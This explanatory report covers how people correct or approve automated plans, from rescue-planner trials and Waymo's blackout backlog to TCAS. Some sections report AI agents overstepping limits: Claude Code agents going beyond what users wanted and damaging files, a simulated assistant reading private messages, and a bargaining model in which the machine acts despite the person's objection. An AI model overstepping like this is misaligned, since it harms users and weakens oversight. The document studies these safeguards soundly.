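There is much less evidence from people who received help they did not want. McCarthy's team counted appointments, admissions, attempts and deaths, but not how many veterans welcomed the call. Crisis Text Line's published figures cover detection and speed, and leave out what texters thought of a visit from the emergency services. The harm of 100 for an unnecessary police visit in the table is therefore a guess, and any real threshold that depends on it is also a guess. A crisis line could improve the guess by asking people, some weeks after a visit, whether it helped and whether they would contact the line again.

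## Correcting a computer's plan in disaster-response trials

After an explosion or a flood, a coordinator may receive a plan for where a whole group of rescuers should go, whereas a counsellor who receives a suicide alert has to respond to one proposal about one person. The coordinator can change part of the plan, but any rescuer she moves is no longer available where the plan had placed them, so correcting one assignment can spoil another.

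### A planner that instructed rescuers directly

*In-the-loop or on-the-loop?* (Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2017) reports University of Nottingham trials run as an outdoor game. A fictional explosion had released a radioactive cloud over a campus area 400 metres square. Players with phones had 30 minutes to bring "targets", such as casualties and fuel, to safe zones. Each player was a medic, soldier, transporter or firefighter, and each target needed two players with the right roles. Players who absorbed too much virtual radiation "died". Only headquarters could see the whole cloud, while players outdoors saw a radiation reading for their own location.

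A planning program paired the players and assigned each pair a target and a safe zone. It used the players' positions, roles and health, along with a forecast of the cloud, to find assignments that would rescue as many targets as possible with little walking. Players could refuse a task, and each refusal constrained the next plan. If a soldier refused a target, for example, the next plan could not send that soldier there. To respond quickly, the program worked out alternatives in advance for every combination of refusals (256 with eight players).

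In the first arrangement, the program sent its instructions straight to the players. It replanned whenever a pair finished a task or someone refused one. Headquarters could watch and send text messages but could not edit the plan.

Over two games the program sent 51 instructions. When it gave a new task to a pair who had just finished one together, they nearly always complied (21 of 23). Players complied half the time when they had to find new partners after finishing a task, and only 22% of the time when an instruction interrupted a task. They followed only one of the 17 instructions to join someone far away. One player took two minutes to reach her new partner, and by then the program had given that partner another task.

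The program accounted for walking distance but not for the effort of leaving a teammate, finding someone else and agreeing on what to do. A refusal also disrupted uninvolved players, because the program replanned for everyone and their tasks changed for no visible reason. Headquarters could do little about this by text message, since players carried out only five of its 16 instructions about tasks.

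### Headquarters corrects the plan first

In the second arrangement, players received no assignments until headquarters approved them. A coordinator asked the program for a plan and could approve it or drag players and targets into different assignments. The coordinator could also tick a "keep" box beside a current assignment and request a new plan that preserved it. Players could still refuse a task, but headquarters decided whether to change it.

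In two more games, the program proposed 45 assignments. Headquarters changed 11, approved the other 34 unedited, and added five of its own. Fischer and colleagues do not count the reasons for the changes, but they describe two episodes in detail.

In one case, the program proposed a new target for a pair because one member had not pressed "accept" for their current target. The coordinator could see on the map that both were already walking towards the current target, so the new task would have interrupted them. The coordinator ticked "keep", requested another plan and approved it, all within 24 seconds of the first request.

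The other episode went badly. At the start of a game, a coordinator called the program's plan "stupid" and replaced three of its four targets with the ones closest to the cloud, saying that the team should get the far ones first. Two players "died" trying to rescue a target from the cloud, headquarters cancelled two assignments, and only one of the three edited assignments succeeded. The coordinator in the first episode had a fact that the program lacked, but this one was applying a different strategy to a plan that already took the cloud's movement into account.

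Coordinators at headquarters also approved some plans too quickly and without discussion. They let through needless changes of partner that they could have prevented by editing the plans.

| | Sent straight to players | Approved by headquarters first |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions sent | 51 | 39 |
| Accepted | 24 (47%) | 30 (77%) |
| Completed | 21 (41%) | 28 (72%) |
| Share of all targets rescued | 71.8% | 70% |

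Fischer and colleagues conclude that performance improved significantly when headquarters approved the plans. Players accepted and completed a larger share of their instructions, but they rescued about the same share of targets. This is possible because players can ignore an instruction without rescuing fewer targets. If a pair ignores a new instruction that would interrupt its current task and finishes that task, it has completed only one of two instructions but lost nothing. Headquarters raised the completion rate partly by filtering out such interruptions.

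The players were probably less confused, which could matter over a longer operation. But the researchers had also improved the players' phone app between the trials, and with only two games per arrangement, differences between the groups could explain much of the result.

### How one edit changes the rest

To correct a plan this way, the coordinator requires an assignment she wants or forbids one she doesn't. The program looks for the best plan that meets this condition. It then shows her the new plan and its consequences, and she approves it, tries another edit or goes back to the original.

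Suppose three rescue teams have to deal with a clinic, a school and a bridge. These invented figures give the minutes each team would need to reach a site and finish the work there:

| | Clinic | School | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team 1** | 10 | 12 | 32 |
| **Team 2** | 15 | 30 | 35 |
| **Team 3** | 25 | 28 | 15 |

Changing one assignment in a plan can slow the whole response, because it limits which teams are left for the other sites. The program sends Team 1 to the school, Team 2 to the clinic and Team 3 to the bridge, which would finish all the work in 15 minutes. The coordinator notices that Team 1 could finish at the clinic sooner than Team 2, and locks in that change. The best remaining plan sends Team 2 to the school and leaves Team 3 at the bridge. The clinic gets its help 5 minutes sooner, but the school waits 18 minutes longer, and the whole plan takes 30 minutes instead of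 15.

An edit can't improve an optimal plan by the program's own measure, because it only removes alternatives. (A program that finds only approximate solutions, like the one in Nottingham, may occasionally do better after an edit by luck.) An edit is worthwhile when the measure leaves out something important. If the clinic is more urgent, the coordinator's edit is right as long as a minute saved there is worth more than 3.6 minutes at the school. It is also right if she knows that a flooded road will delay Team 2 by 20 minutes on its way to the clinic, because the original plan would then take 35 minutes and hers would still take 30.

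She could also have forbidden the program to send Team 2 to the clinic. There are six ways to assign three teams to three sites. Fixing one assignment leaves two possible plans, while forbidding one leaves four. Here both edits lead to the same plan, but in a larger operation the extra options could save time. An operator who knows only that an assignment is bad should therefore forbid it and let the program find the replacement.

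Better still, she could tell the program about the flood, so that it corrects the travel time in every plan it considers. *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control* (2025) describes public transport software that works this way. Staff enter facts missing from the automatic data, such as a cancelled trip, and the software recalculates how long other vehicles should wait at their stops.

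The coordinator also needs to see what her edit would do before she approves it. In Nottingham, the program checked that an edited plan was valid, for instance that each pair had the right roles for its target, but did not predict its outcome. Fischer and colleagues suggest it could simulate the edited plan and point out hazards. A warning that the new route led into the cloud might have saved the two players.

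### Bargaining against a deadline

A coordinator who can edit the plan makes the final decision. Engineers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology have studied a more equal arrangement, in which a person and a machine exchange offers until they agree or run out of time. Rothfuß (2022) develops two models of this negotiation in the doctoral thesis *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making*.

In the negotiation model, each side gives every option a value and begins by offering its favourite. It then sets itself a target that falls as time passes:

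target = U × (1 − (t/T)^(1/ε))

U is the value of a side's favourite option, t is the time elapsed, T is the deadline, and ε describes how readily that side concedes. Each side offers the option with the lowest value that still meets its current target. It accepts the other side's offer once that offer is worth at least as much to it as its own current offer.

Suppose a self-driving car has nine seconds to agree with its passenger on a direction. It rates turning left 1.0, driving straight on 0.6 and turning right 0.2. The passenger insists on driving straight on. With ε = 1, the car's target falls steadily and reaches 0.6 after 3.6 seconds, when the car accepts her choice. With ε = 2 it would accept after 1.4 seconds, and with ε = 0.5 after 5.7. If she wanted to turn right, a car with ε = 1 would accept after 7.2 seconds. The passenger can therefore infer something about how poorly the car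 rates her choice from how long it takes to accept.

*Adaptive Negotiation Model for Human-Machine Interaction on Decision Level* (Rothfuß, Ayllon and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier version of the model, which made this more explicit by attaching one of three intensity levels to each offer. In both versions, the machine can also estimate how readily a person concedes from her earlier offers, and adjust its own ε. This could work against someone who gives in easily, because the machine would learn that holding out works.

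The second model is a war of attrition, a game in which each side loses more the longer it waits and must decide how long to hold out. The machine gives in when it would lose more by waiting further than it can expect to gain. The two models differ most at the deadline. In the negotiation model, the machine's target reaches zero at that point, so as long as it values even its worst option above zero, it will have conceded everything before then. The person therefore gets her way if she never gives in. The war of attrition doesn't guarantee this, and in Rothfuß's version the machine carries out its own choice if there is still no agreement at the deadline. This gives the machine more authority than a rule that lets it act unless vetoed, because it acts even though the person has objected.

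Rothfuß compared both bargaining designs with simpler ones in a driving simulator. At each junction, 33 participants had nine seconds to agree with the car on a direction. They could see the traffic just ahead, while the car had information about traffic further on but was sometimes wrong about the next junction. Participants lost significantly less time in traffic with either bargaining design than when the person or the car always decided. The two bargaining designs did about equally well, despite their opposite rules at the deadline.

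Bargaining probably helped partly because a car that always gave way at once could not show how much a choice mattered. The experiment also favoured bargaining because each side had information the other needed.

The other test was closer to a crisis. Ten experienced operators each guided a simulated search robot that could also steer itself. The robot's software had only the destination to work from, so when operators left the planned route to look at victims, it classed the detour as poor driving and tried to take control. In an older design, either side could switch control to itself, which sometimes led to conflicts over control. A newer design gave them up to four seconds to negotiate. There were 18 collisions with the older design, 12 of them during these conflicts, and eight with the newer one. Ten operators are too few for a firm conclusion, but reducing the conflicts could plausibly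 reduce collisions, since it is hard to steer around obstacles while struggling for the controls.

At least four of the ten wanted a more direct and immediate say, for example by getting control as soon as they asked for it. That seems right for emergencies, because an operator who sees the robot about to hit someone needs control immediately, while a handover to the machine can usually wait a few seconds.

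Bargaining has a more basic limitation. In both of Rothfuß's models, the value of each option stays fixed during a negotiation, so the person can outlast the machine but cannot change its assessment by telling it about a flooded road. The machine also gives in because time has passed, whether or not the person is right. Bargaining works reasonably well when every option is acceptable, but the designer should remove any dangerous option beforehand.

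### Planners that use language models

*Harnessing Large Language Models for Disaster Management* (2025), a survey, notes that researchers have used language models to draft disaster response plans since 2023. More recent systems also let the operator correct the plan in ordinary language. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner for a group of rescue drones. The operator speaks or marks a map, and the planner proposes a mission with a short summary, its reasoning and the code that would control the drones. The drones do not move until the operator confirms the plan. If the operator rejects it, for instance because of a sudden gust of wind, the planner treats the objection as a high-priority constraint on the next plan.

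Ten operators tried four ways of controlling the drones in ten simulated disasters, 400 trials in all. Compared with traditional command interfaces, the planner cut the time to complete a mission by about 64%, raised the success rate by 7% and reduced the operators' reported workload by 43%. Much of the improvement probably came from operators not having to work out routes and commands by hand, so these results are little evidence of how well operators correct a bad plan.

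Ji and colleagues also write that running the confirmed code unchanged completely removes the risk of the language model introducing errors during execution. This does ensure that the drones do what the operator approved. But an operator in a hurry will probably read the summary and not the code, and may approve a mistake that appears only in the code.

Power-grid operators can also try language-model assistants, though mainly for analysis and planning. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a review, describes GAIA, which gives advice and leaves final decisions to human dispatchers, and Grid-Agent, which looks for violations of voltage and other limits and for ways to fix them. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) describes AgentiGrid, which lets users add to the model's instructions or replace existing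 ones during a study.

Tests of such tools with working operators are harder to find. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) presents a first link between language models and grid simulation software but only outlines how to evaluate it. In cybersecurity, *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) reports recovery times up to 22% shorter than with leading general-purpose models, but the tests used logs of past incidents, and the paper leaves trials with security staff for later.

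### A dispatching assistant on German railways

Train dispatchers in Germany already use a planning assistant, though it relies mainly on mathematical optimisation rather than a language model. Zieger and Richta (2025), in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*, describe a pilot by the company that runs most of the country's rail network. In six areas with 500 to 2,200 train journeys a day, the program looks for conflicts, such as two trains due on the same track, and recommends a different order or route. It has 60 seconds to find a plan that minimises delays, and keeps the plan only if it can prove it is within 10% of the best possible.

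The recommendations appear in a separate window. A dispatcher has to read one, find the trains on the main screen, judge the idea and then phone the signal setter, who controls the signals locally. Zieger and Richta report that recommendations therefore go unused, especially in the stressful, conflict-heavy situations the assistant is meant for. Many dispatchers may have had no time to phone, so an unused recommendation is not necessarily a rejection or a sign that they distrust the program.

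The company plans to put the recommendations on the main screen. The dispatcher will accept or reject each one with a click, and accepted recommendations will go to the signal setter, who can do the same. They will need to phone each other only if they disagree. This should save time, but the program also has to treat each rejection as a constraint. It starts each run partly from its previous solution, so without that constraint the dispatcher may see the same recommendation again a minute later.

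A rejection can also affect a neighbouring area. Zieger and Richta describe how the program for one area can pass its planned train times to the program for the next, which then plans around them. If a dispatcher refuses to let a fast train overtake a slow one, the next area's program may already have planned for the fast train to arrive first. The two programs run at different times and may need several runs before their plans are consistent again.

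## Waymo's backlog of approval requests in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request for approval before it crosses. That day the requests arrived faster than workers could answer them.

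Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Some cars waited at junctions and in traffic lanes for answers to their approval requests. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves.

Officials described the effects at a city hearing in March 2026. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and that one dispatcher spent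 53 minutes on hold.

The figure of 1,500 covers stops of two minutes or more, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). It may include some cars more than once, since The Voice of San Francisco gives the total as almost 1,600 stoppages. By either count, the cars made roughly one long stop for every four or five dark signals they crossed.

### Explanations of the failure

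Waymo blamed the number of requests. It wrote that it had introduced the confirmation checks early on as a precaution and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. In January, a Waymo representative told state regulators that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". He declined to say how many cars had stalled or when, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At the March hearing, Waymo apologised but would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

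City officials said moving stalled cars was not their job and that Waymo had answered emergency services far too slowly. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, told KQED that the company's support system was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested three possible causes: the cars lost their wireless connection, they rejected the advice they received, or Waymo had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when there were too many. Waymo's account of a backlog fits the third cause best, though it could also mean that Waymo had too few people.

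If Koopman and Smith are right, teaching Waymo's cars to cross dark signals without asking would not fully solve the problem, because the next event that confuses many cars at once could cause another backlog even if every traffic light is working.

### How the queue grows

Suppose 20 reviewers each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in total. On an ordinary day 10 requests arrive each minute, and nearly every car gets an answer at once. In a blackout 60 arrive each minute, and the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour 600 cars are waiting, and a new request waits 15 minutes while the reviewers answer the 600 ahead of it. If the power came back then and requests fell to 10 a minute, clearing the queue would take another 20 minutes.

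In practice the queue would grow more slowly, but only once many cars were already stuck, because a waiting car sends no further requests.

The company in this example has 20 reviewers, four times as many as it needs in an average minute. If requests have unrelated causes, such as a badly parked van in one street and roadworks in another, more than 25 will arrive in the same minute only about once every 40 days. A manager who looked at a year of ordinary days might conclude that 20 reviewers were too many. But in a blackout, the requests all have the same cause and arrive together. Keeping up with them would take 30 reviewers, who would be idle for five sixths of an ordinary day.

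In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Waymo wrote to Senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven companies about their remote staff, that it bases staffing on expected mileage and past requests by city and time of day. Assistants normally answer in seconds, and the cars resolve most of their questions before anyone replies. Requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved, and Waymo expects to adjust its staffing accordingly.

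This is a sensible way to staff ordinary days, but as the cars improve, the company needs fewer people, so fewer are available when one event causes many cars to send requests at once. Waymo told the hearing that it can add staff as demand rises, though it would have to do so within minutes to prevent a queue like the one above.

### A safe default when no answer comes

A car could stop waiting after a set time and take a safe default action by itself. If each car in the example waits at most two minutes, then after the first four minutes, 20 of the 60 cars that ask each minute get no answer. A third of the cars then take the default action, so it has to be good enough for everyday use, even if the designers meant it as a last resort.

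When a driverless vehicle gets no answer, the usual default is to pull over. Gerardo Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that if nobody answers one of Aurora's driverless trucks, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as leaving the freeway. Waymo's cars can also pull over if they lose contact with the remote staff. On 20 December the answers were late but the cars had probably not lost contact, so a rule for lost contact might not have applied.

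*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, points out that pulling over also assumes that the car can reach the roadside without help. In a traffic jam it may have to stop in its lane, which may be safe for its passenger but not for someone waiting for an ambulance. Waymo wrote to Markey that its cars sometimes ask for help even when they could confidently proceed. In those cases, a better default at a dark signal is probably for the car to treat it as a four-way stop and cross unless an operator vetoes the move.

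### One approval for every car

A supervisor could also set one rule for the whole fleet, such as treating dark signals in the outage area as four-way stops unless someone is directing traffic, as police were at some junctions. If this settled five of every six requests, it would release 500 of the 600 waiting cars at once, and the reviewers could clear the other 100 in just over three minutes. Waymo's main change after the blackout was similar. It now gives its cars information about regional power outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

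A mistake in the rule, however, affects every car. If the rule is wrong at one crossing in 1,000, there will be seven mistakes in 7,000 crossings, and nobody checks those crossings beforehand. Individual approval would prevent these mistakes only if the reviewers noticed them, and reviewers make mistakes too. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information.

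### Answering the most urgent requests first

Sorting requests by urgency can greatly reduce the harm, though it doesn't shorten the queue. Suppose four of the 60 requests each minute come from cars that are blocking a junction or an emergency vehicle. If reviewers always take these first, they can answer each one within about a minute. They then have time for 36 of the other 56, so after half an hour an ordinary request waits about 17 minutes instead of 15. Waymo told the hearing that it had created such a triage system, but gave few details.

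It is hard to tell which requests are urgent. A car may not detect that an ambulance two streets away needs to get past it. The ambulance's dispatcher would know, but in December might have been on hold with Waymo. San Francisco's fire and emergency departments wanted to send their "avoid the area" notices directly to Waymo's software, which would help, but Waymo would not commit to this at the hearing. Since July 2026, a state law has required companies to let emergency services reach a person within 30 seconds.

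Cars also block each other. Smith notes that staff may have to free particular cars before others can move, which is hard if the system treats each request separately. For example, answering the last car in a line of ten doesn't help while the cars ahead of it are still stopped.

### More authority for the machine in an emergency

A company could also let its cars do more without approval once someone has declared an emergency. A five-second confirmation can be worth having even if it rarely changes what the car does, but a 15-minute one usually is not.

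This goes further than one approval for every dark signal because it also covers questions that nobody has considered yet. It can go wrong if the emergency is of a different kind. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets in the city during a storm on 18 November 2026. More decisive driving helps at a dark traffic light, but it could take a car into deep water. The extra authority should therefore be limited to particular actions in a particular kind of emergency.

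The company can also put fewer cars on the road, which reduces approval requests without giving the cars more authority. Zoox, another robotaxi company, wrote to Markey that it may do this when its remote staff are busy. Waymo reduced its fleet before the November storm and then paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). That seems better than waiting for a backlog, though it did not prevent every blockage and left people without taxis in heavy rain.

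Crowds also caused trouble on 4 July 2026, when more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show and others later blocked key streets. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked California to make companies prove they are ready for such events before sending cars to them. Neither the July nor the November reports mention a backlog of requests, so Waymo's changes after the blackout may have worked as intended without covering these cases.

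### Approving the actions of software agents

To keep up with 60 requests a minute, the 20 reviewers in the example would have had to spend 20 seconds on each request instead of 30. No cars would have waited, but the reviewers might have approved requests they should have refused. Something similar seems to happen with AI software agents, which write code, edit files and run commands, and often ask the user to approve each action.

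Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of the agent's requests for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

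Anthropic sells the tool and was explaining why it had made the automated check the default. The testers also had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the check missed 17%. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves.

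Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. This may be partly because a plan gives them more to disagree with, but it suggests that people think more carefully about one question covering a whole task than about 50 questions covering its steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then reviewing it as a batch.

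Many users respond to frequent approval requests by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. People may keep approving requests because they are tired or facing deadlines rather than because they trust the agent more, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners. A company could therefore be wrong to treat every approval as evidence that the agent needs less supervision.

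One possible solution, approving whole classes of action in advance, did not work well in an experiment in Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages. One group decided on each action individually. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four classes of action, such as spending money or deleting things.

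The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but people with rules blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% for those who reviewed each action. They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, so they still had to make most decisions case by case, and they approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they saw. It is unclear why they were more lenient, and part of the difference may come from recruitment, since Yan assigned all the later participants to the group with rules. Still, the result shows that a class rule saves work only if someone is willing to say yes or no in advance. Waymo's engineers can study thousands of crossings before they set a rule for dark signals, while Yan's participants had seen two examples of each class.

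Fewer requests also need close review if people can undo the results. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, suggests that agents should let low-risk actions proceed, ask about risky ones and save checkpoints so users can reverse mistakes. A checkpoint may restore a deleted file in seconds, but it can't undo the 40-minute delay to an ambulance stuck behind a stalled car.

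## Aircraft collision warnings that pilots must follow

Waymo's remote staff and Claude Code users are supposed to judge each request before approving it, but airline pilots are supposed to obey instructions from their collision avoidance system, even if an air traffic controller has told them to do the opposite. The rule became this strict after a collision in 2002.

### How TCAS chooses a manoeuvre

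Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their identity and altitude. TCAS calculates each aircraft's distance from how long the reply takes, and uses a series of replies to estimate how soon that aircraft will be closest and how far away it will be then.

The first warning, "traffic, traffic", comes 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach, according to *ACAS Safety Letter* (2022). It is only meant to prepare the crew. If the danger persists, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb", which is the proposed action that the pilot must respond to.

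TCAS follows fixed rules, which Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) describe in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. It first projects a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming the pilot takes five seconds to react, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft. It then chooses the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that leaves enough distance. When both aircraft have TCAS, the one with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb". The second aircraft may then choose only from the downward manoeuvres.

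*TCAS-Alarm über dem Atlantik* (2026) reports that an Iberia Airbus and an Air Europa Boeing were flying towards each other at 36,000 feet near the Canary Islands on 10 July 2026 when TCAS alerted both crews. The Airbus descended 500 feet, the Boeing climbed 400 feet, and both continued safely.

Simulations suggest that TCAS reduces the risk of a collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews respond.

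### How ACAS X computes its advice

Engineers found TCAS hard to improve because changing one rule could have unexpected effects elsewhere. TCAS also gave more unnecessary alerts as air traffic grew. Its successor, ACAS X, replaces most of the rules with a table of numbers that engineers compute in advance by optimisation. The American standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), but TCAS will stay in use alongside it for many years.

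The optimisation assigns a very large penalty to a collision and small penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. A computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach. For every combination of altitudes, vertical speeds and time remaining, it considers each possible advisory and the situations that might follow, including ones where the pilot reacts late. It averages the penalties of those situations, weighted by probability, and stores the result. In flight, ACAS X looks up the current situation and picks the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

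Because its sensors are imperfect, the system also averages each action's penalty over the situations it might be in. Suppose it estimates a 70% chance that the other aircraft will pass above and a 30% chance that it will pass below. Moving the right way has a penalty of 20, moving the wrong way 200, and waiting another second 40. Descending then has an expected penalty of 74 and climbing 146, so the system waits. Some seconds later, the estimated chance that the other aircraft will pass above is 95%, but the penalty for moving the wrong way has risen to 900 and the penalty for waiting to 300. Descending now has an expected penalty of 64, so the system tells the pilot to descend. These numbers are invented, but the real table also favours waiting when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and it is unclear which will end up higher.

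### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The official account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

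The controller was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. He was moving between two workstations because he was also handling a delayed Airbus. Maintenance work had disabled the visual alert that would have shown him the conflict about two and a half minutes before the collision. It had also cut the direct telephone lines, so controllers in Karlsruhe, who saw the danger, could not reach him in eleven attempts.

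| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warned both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller told the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeated his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS told the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reported a "TCAS descent", which the controller did not hear |
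| 8 | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev was already starting its descent when its crew received a TCAS command to climb. A copilot with no duties on that flight pointed out the "climb" command. The captain answered, "He is guiding us down." The pilot at the controls briefly eased the descent, then steepened it after the controller spoke again. The controller also said that the other aircraft was ahead to the right, when it was ahead to the left. He saw the Tupolev descending, thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS throughout. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

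The rules at the time help explain the captain's choice. International guidance told pilots to use TCAS but also to exercise their "best judgement". The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS advisory, but elsewhere it called the controller's instructions and the crew's own lookout the most important means of avoiding a collision. None of the crew had practised with TCAS in a simulator. BFU listed the contradictory rules among the causes of the accident, along with the controller's late instruction, the descent against the advisory and the staffing in Zurich.

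*ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), published that same month by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, describes another conflict between a controller and TCAS. The controller told a Boeing 737 to descend just before TCAS instructed the oncoming aircraft to descend too.

### Why one crew's override defeats the advice to both

At that altitude, TCAS issues its advisory about 35 seconds before the closest approach. If a pilot takes five seconds to react and then climbs or descends at the standard 1,500 feet a minute, the aircraft moves 750 feet in the remaining 30 seconds. For two aircraft that start level with each other, this gives the following vertical distances, ignoring the few seconds it takes to reach that rate:

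| | Boeing descends | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev climbs** | 1,500 feet | 750 feet |
| **Tupolev stays level** | 750 feet | 0 feet |
| **Tupolev descends** | 0 feet | 750 feet |

BFU says the controller's instruction would have averted the collision had TCAS not reacted. But the Boeing was descending on the advice of its own TCAS, so the Tupolev's descent removed the separation that the Boeing's crew was creating. Even if the Tupolev's crew had ignored TCAS, staying level would have been much safer than descending. The Tupolev's captain may not have known that a TCAS instruction to climb normally means the other aircraft is being told to descend.

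TCAS can reverse its advice when a crew does the opposite. The version on these aircraft could do so only if the reversal would increase separation and the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. BFU found that the conditions were not met, so TCAS kept instructing the Tupolev crew to climb.

Always giving the controller priority would not have prevented the collision either. The controller had spoken only to the Tupolev, so the Boeing's crew had no conflicting instruction and would still have followed TCAS. His radar also updated only every 12 seconds, while TCAS recalculated every second. If both crews give TCAS priority, they follow coordinated instructions without anyone having to tell the controller first.

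### The rule and its exceptions

Three months after the accident, BFU recommended that international rules require pilots to follow TCAS whatever the controller says, and the rules now do. In guidance based on those rules, IATA, the airlines' association, tells pilots to follow TCAS advisories promptly, even if they conflict with the controller's instructions, and to inform the controller of any deviation. Once controllers know that an aircraft is responding to TCAS, they must stop giving it instructions to keep it apart from other aircraft.

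The main exception is that pilots may refuse an advisory that would endanger the aircraft, for instance because the aircraft is close to the ground, it cannot climb fast enough or another kind of warning is more urgent. The BFU recommended that even then pilots should never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory.

However, the US aviation regulator lets a crew disregard the advisory if they can definitely see the aircraft that triggered it and keep clear of that aircraft, according to a circular quoted in the pilots' forum thread *Crew ignored TCAS RA* (2016). The crew then becomes responsible for avoiding a collision, and the regulator warns that the other aircraft may be manoeuvring in response to its own TCAS.

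### How often pilots follow the advice

*TCAS RA Survey* reports a EUROCONTROL survey of the five years to 2017, with 3,800 responses from pilots in 90 countries. It estimates that crews failed to follow about 11% of advisories. The most common reason, in 45% of these cases, was that the pilots could see the other aircraft or were already avoiding it. In another 15%, the advisory ended before they could respond, and in 11% they were close to the ground. EUROCONTROL considers about 38% of the cases potentially legitimate, but does not accept seeing the other aircraft as a valid reason.

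Compliance looks much worse in radar data. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 advisories over busy parts of Europe. According to IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal by the international federations of controllers and pilots, an early edition of this study found that crews followed only 38% of advisories correctly and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34%.

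Part of the gap comes from how the study measured compliance. It checked the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory. A pilot in level flight who responds exactly as expected takes five seconds to react and another 3.1 seconds to reach the required descent rate, which is just too late to count as compliant. A pilot who was climbing would need longer still, and might be counted as moving in the opposite direction while correctly slowing the climb.

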